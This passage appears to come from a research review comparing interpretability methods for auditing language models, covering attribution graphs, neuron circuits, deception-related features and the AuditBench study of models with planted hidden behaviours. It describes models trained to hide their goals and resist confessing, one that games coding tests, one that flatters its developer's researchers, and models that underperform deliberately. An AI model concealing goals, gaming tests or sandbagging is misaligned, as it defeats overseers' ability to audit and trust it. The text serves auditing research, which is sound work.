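Some of the gaps come from the method's design. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the cosine example, the graph couldn't show why the model paid attention to the user's hint. Graphs also leave out inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick that got the model to begin answering a dangerous request, and the graph couldn't show why the features for refusal didn't activate. In a safety audit, the fact that those features stayed inactive might be the most important one about the case.

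Other gaps come from the learned features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations at one layer, so up to 35% was unexplained, and that part could be important.

The features can also give a misleading account of the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small logical model whose circuit is known. The transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it. The usual penalty for many active features can encourage this. Interaction methods that minimise the total strength of the rules have a similar problem, because the shortest description of a model's behaviour need not be the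 true one.

Labels are another source of error. One "Texas" feature in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. A reader who sees only the label "Texas" wouldn't know about the legal meaning, which probably had little to do with this answer but could matter in another prompt.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that, once the transcoders exist, computing a graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Reading the graph takes longer. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting some of the follow-up tests. If the three quarters of prompts that fail take as long, each useful graph takes four to eight hours of skilled work.

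Language models can do some of the labelling. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports useful results on 15 reference graphs from one model. Its method for grouping features does not use their layer, position in the prompt or connections to each other, which a human reader would normally consider.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready their method is for safety audits. They think it would quite likely miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing wrong should only slightly lower an auditor's estimate of the danger.

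### Circuits made of neurons

Circuits made of the model's own neurons have no reconstruction error and need no transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these circuits can be as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Measuring each neuron before the layer mixes its neurons' outputs together made this possible, as did replacing Integrated Gradients with RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the network.

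Their main test was grammatical agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The score m is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong verb forms. They replaced every neuron outside a proposed circuit C with its average activity and calculated

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)],

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average activity. A perfect circuit scores 1. They then replaced the circuit itself and kept everything else, which should give a score of 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to both targets on sentences held out from the search.

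This test is a form of masking inside the network, so it also depends on the baseline. And a list of neurons doesn't explain how they work together. When the researchers also pruned the connections, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Changing just one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

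Some neurons fit their group's name only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". The interventions show that each group as a whole affects the answer, but they don't show that every neuron in the group fits its label.

### Do interactions transfer better than neurons?

Zhang and colleagues argue for interactions partly on the grounds that neurons don't transfer between models. They found that Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama shared a high proportion of their one-part and two-part interactions, but their main text reports no comparable experiment on neurons.

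Interactions are also easier to compare across models than circuits are. The words "capital" and "Dallas" are the same inputs for every model, so a researcher can compare their interaction directly. Neuron 2,520 in layer 19 of one model has no natural counterpart in another, so a researcher first has to match neurons by what they do.

The Dallas experiments are a fairer comparison, and in them the same six roles appeared in two models from different companies. This is only one example, and Arora and colleagues knew the six categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, but it still casts doubt on the claim that internal structure doesn't transfer. The "say a capital" neuron also had a consistent effect across many questions, so at least some neurons transfer between inputs.

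### Features linked to deception

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to lying and deception, and showed that changing such features can change the model's output. They also caution that having a concept of lying, being able to lie and lying are different. Deception features should be active, for example, when a model processes a crime novel.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, go further by tracing how such features connect. They gave Qwen3-4B 100 prompts containing a random string and an instruction to keep it hidden, then asked for the string. Starting from words such as "private" and "hidden", they followed the graphs of these connections by hand and noted features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if changing its strength switched the model between revealing the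 string and withholding it, which left them with 112 features.

They then tested the ten most common features together. Suppression set each active feature to −4 times its normal activity, and amplification set it to 6 times. The table also includes a test of the two features with the most outgoing connections among the ten, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information". The controls for that test were all 28 pairs of the other eight features.

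| Features changed | Suppression: withholding became revealing | Amplification: revealing became withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common | 100% | 21% |
| Two most connected | 100% | 17.3% |
| Average of the 28 control pairs | 45.8% | 3.7% |

The suppression result is fairly convincing, because a model is unlikely to produce the right random string by accident. The amplification result is harder to interpret. The researchers counted any answer that didn't reveal the string as deceptive, so a garbled answer would count too. Amplifying the ten features also made the model reveal the string in half the cases where it had been withholding it, the opposite of the expected effect.

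The controls show that the two features are unusually influential among those already selected for secrecy. Unrelated features would have better tested whether such large changes disrupt the model in general. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the pair, but ranking it against 28 controls can't give a value below about 0.03, so the smaller figure must rely on a further statistical assumption. The researchers also used the same 100 prompts to choose the ten features and to test them.

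More importantly, Lim and colleagues define deception as intentionally withholding information under explicit instructions. Withholding a password on instruction need not create a false belief, so it isn't deception in the sense that matters to an auditor. The experiment shows that a few features control secrecy in one small model, but not that those features would be active when a model lies without being told to, or inactive when a model honestly declines to answer.

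### Which tools find hidden behaviours?

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on the 56 AuditBench models. They had planted each of the 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour, and had used two methods to train each version not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

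| Tools | Models tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | all 56 | 35.5% |
| Chat and many raw-text completions | all 56 | 58.0% |
| Chat and many simulated user messages | all 56 | 53.2% |
| Chat and many forced openings to the answer | all 56 | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | easiest group | 40.2% |
| Chat and one white-box tool (average of five) | easiest group | 46.9% |

In the second to fourth rows, a helper model writes varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than chat alone. White-box tools, which use the model's internal activations, helped most on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools reduced the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

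Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. They did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8. But activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15.

Part of the problem was that the agent didn't follow up on specific evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and puzzles. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same features.

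None of the 13 configurations in AuditBench included an interaction method or full circuit tracing. The sparse-autoencoder tool listed the features that were active on 50 general prompts, but didn't trace how they affected one another or the answer. AuditBench is therefore evidence against relying on lists of features, but it doesn't show how well attribution graphs would have done.

Interaction methods would have worked poorly on many of these models unless another tool first supplied a prompt that triggered the behaviour. For example, one behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent find it. When a prompting tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

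Human auditors have had some success too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find the hidden goal of the model that exploited flaws in reward models, and three succeeded. But in another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

All these models had planted faults, which may be easier to find than faults that develop during ordinary training. Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to an audit of a released model. But they selected cases where their method worked, so their results can't show how many problems a systematic audit would miss.

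### The three methods compared

The table compares the methods on the five tests for an explanation, and on access and cost.

| | First-order scores | Interactions | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Poor when parts combine | Good on masked inputs, less certain on natural edits | Can predict the effects of internal changes, with little testing on edited prompts |
| Reasons | Show which parts matter | Show how parts combine | Can show intermediate steps |
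| Discovery | People often overlook unfamiliar cues | Limited to the parts chosen for masking | Can reveal concepts absent from the prompt, if the features capture them |
| Transfer | Describe one input | Describe one input, though simple rules often recur | Describe one prompt, though some features and neurons keep their role in others |
| Concealment | Can locate some known triggers | Untested on deceptive language models | Traced one hidden goal that the researchers already knew |
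| Access | Often only queries that return a score | Queries that return a score, though many implementations need internals | Weights and activations, and usually trained features |
| Cost per explanation | One backward pass to thousands of calls | 1,024 calls for ten parts, about 43,000 for 1,000 words with SPEX | Seconds to minutes of computing, then up to two hours of reading |

Once someone has trained the features, an attribution graph can take less computing than a SPEX analysis of a long prompt. Circuit analysis is limited more by human time than by computing, and most of all by access to the model. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have reimplemented attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. An outside auditor can trace circuits in a closed model only if the company provides access to its internals.

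### Interactions between internal components

The "parts" in an interaction analysis can also be components inside the model. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They analyzed three layers at a time, using multiple-choice questions about US history. The score v(S) was the model's accuracy when the heads in S worked normally and the other heads in those layers output zero.

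When ProxySPEX was used to choose which attention heads to remove, the pruned models were more accurate on new questions than models pruned with a first-order fit or with the best of 5,000 random selections. This held at three levels of pruning, in early, middle and late layers. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Analyzing heads this way helps fill a gap in attribution graphs, which hold attention fixed. But accuracy over a set of questions doesn't explain any single answer, and the analysis doesn't show what information each head moves.

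Interactions could also clarify the graphs. Suppose two active features each add 1 to the input of a third feature, which activates only above a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, the third feature needs both (an AND rule), and if it is 0.5, either is enough (an OR rule). The graph has the same two edges in both cases. Suppressing the two features separately and together would distinguish the two rules.

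For the Dallas example, a researcher could treat the six groups of neurons as the parts and test every combination in only 64 runs, few enough to compute all the dividends exactly. The dividend of "Texas" and "capital" would measure whether the model needs both to answer "Austin", and the other dividends would show how much of the answer comes from the direct route from "Dallas". Butler and colleagues instead recommend first using input interactions to find which words matter, then tracing how the model uses them. An auditor with access to the weights could do both, starting with the prompt and then using the graph to choose a few internal groups to test.
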